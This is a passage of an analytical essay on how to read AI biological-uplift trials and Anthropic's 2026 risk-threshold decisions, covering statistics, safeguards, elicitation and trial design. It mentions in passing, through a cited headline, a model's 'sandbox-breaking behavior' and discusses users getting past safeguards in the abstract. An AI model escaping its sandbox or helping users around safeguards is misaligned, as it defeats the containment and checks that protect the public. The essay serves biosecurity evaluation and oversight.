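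The statistical test supports only the first half of the first premise. Someone who is 95% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 70% sure that all seven are true (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). If any premise is false, the trial doesn't show that X is harmless, though it may be.

### Errors the interval leaves out

A confidence interval allows for chance but not for people breaking the rules. Suppose 20% of the control group secretly use X, as effectively as the treatment group does. The trial then measures only 80% of X's effect, so the upper end of the 90% interval, 4.4 points, corresponds to a true uplift of

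4.4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.5 points,

and the trial no longer rules out 5.

The developer can reply by measuring what share of the control group used X. The verdict on X holds if that share is no more than about 12%. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 5% of the control group admitted to using AI. Some people may not admit it, so activity logs are better evidence than self-reports.

### The model in the trial and the model in use

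Companies keep adjusting safeguards after release. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A trial that ended in July would have tested a much stricter product than the one customers had a month later. The result on a virology task might not have changed, because Anthropic was trying to reduce false alarms and still blocked work in virology and toxicology. Only a new test could confirm that.

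When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, the older Claude Opus 5 answers the user instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A trial of Fable 5.2 on biology tasks with its safeguards on would therefore partly be a trial of Opus 5.

Testing without safeguards avoids both problems. Safeguards normally only take help away, so if X adds less than the margin without them, it should also add less than the margin with them. The inference doesn't work the other way round. Imagine a model, Y, that adds 20 points without safeguards, and suppose its safeguards stop 95% of people from getting useful help. A trial with the safeguards on would measure

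20 × 0.05 = 1 point.

If someone then published a trick that let half of all users past the safeguards, the uplift would be 10 points. Researchers also can't work backwards from the trial to a useful limit, because an upper end of 4.4 points with the safeguards on would be consistent with an uplift of up to 88 points without them (4.4 ÷ 0.05).

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model in version 5.2. But a null result for Fable would be very weak evidence about Mythos, which vetted biologists can use.

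Ordinary benchmarks can hide the difference. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks that a model carries out alone, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Evidently few tasks did. The gap could be far larger on biology research, where Fable blocks most requests.

A null result from a test with safeguards on applies to the model as sold. To keep relying on that result, the developer needs separate evidence that the safeguards will hold and that nobody will steal the weights. A company that publishes its weights can't provide that evidence.

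### Whether participants got enough out of the model

A null result might reflect clumsy use or a lack of tools. METR notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

Researchers can check whether weak elicitation explains a null result by letting the model attempt the task alone or by pairing some participants with a skilled user. If either does much better than ordinary participants, the verdict of no uplift applies only to people with similar skills to those participants. A model can't do laboratory work alone, so for laboratory tasks researchers would need a third group with much longer training in using the model. If forty hours of practice with the model produced no more successes than four hours did, weak elicitation would be a less likely explanation for the null result.

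No trial can prove that its elicitation was good enough, but the elicitation only has to match what the people of concern could do.

### The people and the routes

The average uplift can be small even when some participants gain a lot. Suppose X adds 15 points for the fifth of participants who have some laboratory training and nothing for everyone else. The average uplift is then 3 points, and a large enough trial would rule out an average of 5. But people with some training may be among the most likely to attempt the harmful task. Testing whether their own uplift is below 5 points would take at least 423 of them in each arm of the trial, or about 2,115 people per arm if they made up a fifth of recruits. Recruiting only people with training would cost much less.

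People who intend harm won't volunteer for these studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues point out that these participants' motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. A participant paid by the hour has little reason to keep trying after ten failures. Large bonuses for finishing would help, but they can't reproduce the determination of someone who has planned an attack for years.

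Researchers also disagree about whether to test novices or experts. There are far more novices, so even a small uplift could affect many people. But experts are closer to success, and models can become useful to them sooner than to novices, because experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. Past attackers have included people with graduate degrees in science, such as members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

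A null result among novices doesn't establish that the model gives no uplift to experts, let alone to teams of them. Trials with expert teams are harder to run because, as METR explains, experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

A trial also covers only some of the ways someone could cause harm. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on pathways nobody studied. A misuser can pick the pathway on which the model helps most, so the verdict depends on the largest uplift across pathways, not the average.

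The best way to get from a null result to a verdict of no uplift is to test a step that every route to the harm requires. If only 3% of people can manage that step, with or without the model, then the model can't raise overall success above 3%, however much it helps elsewhere. But researchers have to be sure that no route avoids the step, and a capable model might find one they missed.

Another reply is that models that do well in one field tend to do well in others, which is one reason METR's post treats the laboratory trial as informative about other threats. This is weaker support, because scores in two fields can rise together from one model to the next even if people gain a lot from AI in one field and almost nothing in the other.

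### The alternative, and how long the result lasts

A null result is more likely when the control group has better resources. In the running example, model B added 7 points over the internet alone but only 1 point for people who already had model A. If the control group in a trial of B could use A, the trial could produce a null result even though B adds 7 points over the internet alone.

A null result is more convincing when the control group has weaker tools. Anthropic's trials compare Claude with the internet alone, although the company's stated baseline includes the best models of 2023. If such a trial ruled out a meaningful uplift, Claude would presumably add little for people with 2023 models either, unless the old and new models helped only when used together.

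Changes over time are harder to account for, because people will get better at using X after the trial ends. If growing skill added 0.2 points a month to X's uplift, the upper end of the interval, at 4.4 points, would pass the margin after about three months. Nobody knows the real rate, so a verdict should have an expiry date. It should also end early after events such as a loosened filter, a new tool, or a jump in X's performance when skilled users retest it.

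### When two studies disagree

Suppose a study with multi-model access, including X, finds an uplift of 8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 14.1. The single-model trial of X found 1.4 points and a null result. One result is statistically significant and the other isn't, but that alone doesn't show that they conflict. The results differ by 6.6 points, with a standard error of

√(3.1² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.58 points,

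so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to +13.6. Chance could explain the disagreement.

If the studies really disagree, another model in the multi-model study may have provided the help, or people may have needed X together with another model. The studies may also have differed in their tasks, participants, safeguards or version of X. A new trial could separate most of these explanations by repeating the multi-model study's conditions with four groups: the internet alone, X alone, every model except X, and the full set. Most of the explanations predict different success rates across these groups.

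| Explanation | X alone | The set without X | The full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model supplied the help | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| People needed X together with another model | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| X helps here, despite the null result in its own trial | 13% | 5% to 13% | 13% |
| The multi-model result was a fluke | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, X adds nothing alone, as its trial found, but releasing X would still raise success by 8 points for people who have the other models. In the third, researchers would have to repeat X's trial to find out whether the null result came from chance or from the trial's different conditions. With about 326 people per group, or 1,304 in all, the new trial would have 90% power to show that uplift is below 5 points if the model adds nothing.

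Conversely, a trial of X alone may find an uplift of 10 points while a sound multi-model study that includes X finds none. The second result doesn't invalidate the first, because someone who knows that X is the best model can use it and ignore the rest. Participants in the multi-model study may have chosen weaker models, or conflicting answers may have confused them.

To tell these apart, researchers could give one group the full set of models and another the full set plus the advice that X works best. Suppose 15% succeed with X alone and 10% with the full set. If the advice raises the rate to 15%, people had been choosing badly. If the rate stays at 10% even though people follow the advice, the other models are probably interfering. If the full set reaches 15% without advice, the earlier study missed the effect by chance or tested something different. A developer who has to act before anyone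 runs this trial should rely on the positive result for X.

### Wording the verdict

A verdict on X might read:

> A trial that ended on 30 September 2026 gave laboratory novices eight weeks to complete three named tasks. Access to X (July 2026 version, safeguards off, web search on) raised the share who completed all three by less than 5 percentage points compared with the internet alone (estimate 1.4, upper limit 4.4).

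Anyone who says "X gives no uplift" is claiming that the model has zero effect for experts as well as novices, on every task, with any safeguards, from now on, which is much more than any trial could support.

The longer sentence lets people with different concerns use the same result. A regulator who thinks 3 points would matter can see that the upper limit is 4.4, so the trial doesn't clear X by that standard, and a biosecurity official worried about trained scientists can see that it didn't include any. Such details are often missing. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that model cards often make it "very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether participants had a day or a week.

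A journalist will want a shorter version, such as "In a 2026 trial, X without safeguards added less than 5 points to novices' success at three laboratory tasks." This is still true, although it omits the control group and the time limit. If a null result doesn't exclude the margin, the accurate wording is "the trial could not rule out a 5-point uplift", which is rightly less reassuring.

### Models released without a trial

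Most models never get an uplift trial of their own. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic ran no uplift trials and no tests with outside experts on chemical or biological risks. Anthropic had already put a stronger model, Mythos Preview, through the full set of evaluations, including uplift trials, and judged it to be below CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It argued that Opus 4.8 must also be below CB-2 because it was no more capable than Mythos Preview in these fields.

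The automated tests mostly supported this ranking. Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life-science tests, equalled it on one and beat it on one. The results were similar on the tests focused on biological weapons, with two exceptions.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 (end to end) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
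| Long-form virology, task 2 (end to end) | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion (passes out of 10) | 7 | 0 |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |

Anthropic attributed the 7-to-0 result on the screening test to the grading script wrongly penalising a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview had taken. If so, the test can't show which of the two models is better.

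In the RNA test, models predict how well sequences will work, and Opus 4.8 was slightly better across all the sequences. Anthropic added a measure restricted to the top 5%, because in practice people would develop only the best candidates, and Opus 4.8 did much worse on it. The reason is sensible, and the original gap was tiny. But a developer who can add measures after seeing the scores could explain away almost any exception, so Anthropic should set the measures in advance.

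Even if the ranking is right, the argument shows at most that Opus 4.8 gives no more uplift than Mythos Preview. This is a narrower conclusion than "no uplift", because Anthropic never found that Mythos Preview gave none, and biologists wrote better protocols with it. The argument is also subject to all the uncertainty of the Mythos Preview evaluations, where the internet-only group had six people.

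A more capable model might not always help its users more. In Anthropic's protocol trials, people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. The difference could be due to chance, but a weaker model could also suit its users better because its explanations are clearer. The number of people who can use a model also matters. Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, while Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's most capable model open to everyone, so the same uplift per person could reach far more people through Opus 4.8.

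The "similarly safe" provision in the EU's Code of Practice allows the same kind of inference. Suppose X is the reference model, with an upper limit of 4.4 points, and a new model's test scores are close enough to X's that it probably adds at most 1 point more. The new model's upper limit is then 5.4 points, which is above the margin that X stayed below. A reference model's upper limit should therefore be below the margin by more than the difference the provision allows between the two models.

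A developer with no tested model for comparison has only benchmarks, which can rule out uplift from a very weak model but not from a strong one. All the recent Claude models score above the expert average of 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test, but that result is compatible with a large uplift or with none.

### Trials twice a year

Luca Righetti, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, wrote the METR post that proposes running pooled trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the releases in between. He argues that finding people who can organise the trials is harder than funding them, since the laboratory trial's cost is comparable to the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Companies could share the cost, or government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

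Righetti says the plan works only if releases are partly reversible, the danger between trials is tolerable, and the wait for the next trial is not too long. The wait could be long, because a model released just after one trial began would not be tested until the next began six months later, and that trial might run for two months. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. At that pace, the public would learn about the model about 14 months after its release, when the company might already have retired it. An experienced team could work faster, and developers could see the results before publication.

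Under this plan, a regulator would learn how much a set of recent models helps people but not how much any one of them does. The benchmarks wouldn't provide that information soon, because two trials a year would produce only four comparisons between benchmark scores and human results in two years, each for a whole set of models. The plan would be much more useful if every trial included an extra group with only the most capable model. That group would share the laboratory, staff and control group, and it would provide a tested model, which arguments like the one for Opus 4.8 need.

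### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic handles doubt differently at its two thresholds. At CB-1, which covers known weapons, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it treats its most capable models as if they had and applies strong safeguards. When suitable safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. This approach is cautious, but it means the public learns less about how much these models help beginners.

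Uncertainty alone has not led Anthropic to conclude that a model crosses the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic reworded this threshold between its April and May decisions. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" people such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The new version requires a model to replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic calls this a clarification and says its earlier reasons for clearing models would still apply.

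The change became important in June, when Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That finding is close to the old wording, except that the old threshold also specified the scale of the damage. Comparing the April and June verdicts therefore requires knowing which threshold each one used.

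In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model produced few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the well-resourced team in Anthropic's definition may include people with recent doctorates from leading universities, who might catch many of those mistakes. A trial could count how many they catch. Anthropic still restricted the model's help with sensitive biology research, as it had for Mythos 5, so a wrong verdict would do less harm.

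Besides objecting to that decision's reliance on a few experts, the outside reviewers suspected weak elicitation in the RNA test. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours and a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources. A larger budget might have raised the model's score, which Anthropic could check by rerunning the test at several budgets.

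Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic judged that it, too, was below CB-2. Help Net Security lists the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design among the organisations that tested the underlying model before release, but doesn't say whether any of them checked Anthropic's judgment about biological risk.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the verdict and quotes some of the evidence from Anthropic's system card. Participants used the model for 16 hours on each of two design problems. Most said they could not have finished in that time without it (13 of 16 on one problem and 14 of 16 on the other). Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. As in the earlier crop exercise, guesses about work without the model can't replace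 a control group.

thezvi also asks what score would have put the model over the threshold, and Anthropic's published reasoning doesn't give one. It could name a figure before the next evaluation, such as 7 out of 10 for feasibility from a team with no specialist. Experts might dispute the 7, but they could do so before anyone knew the result.
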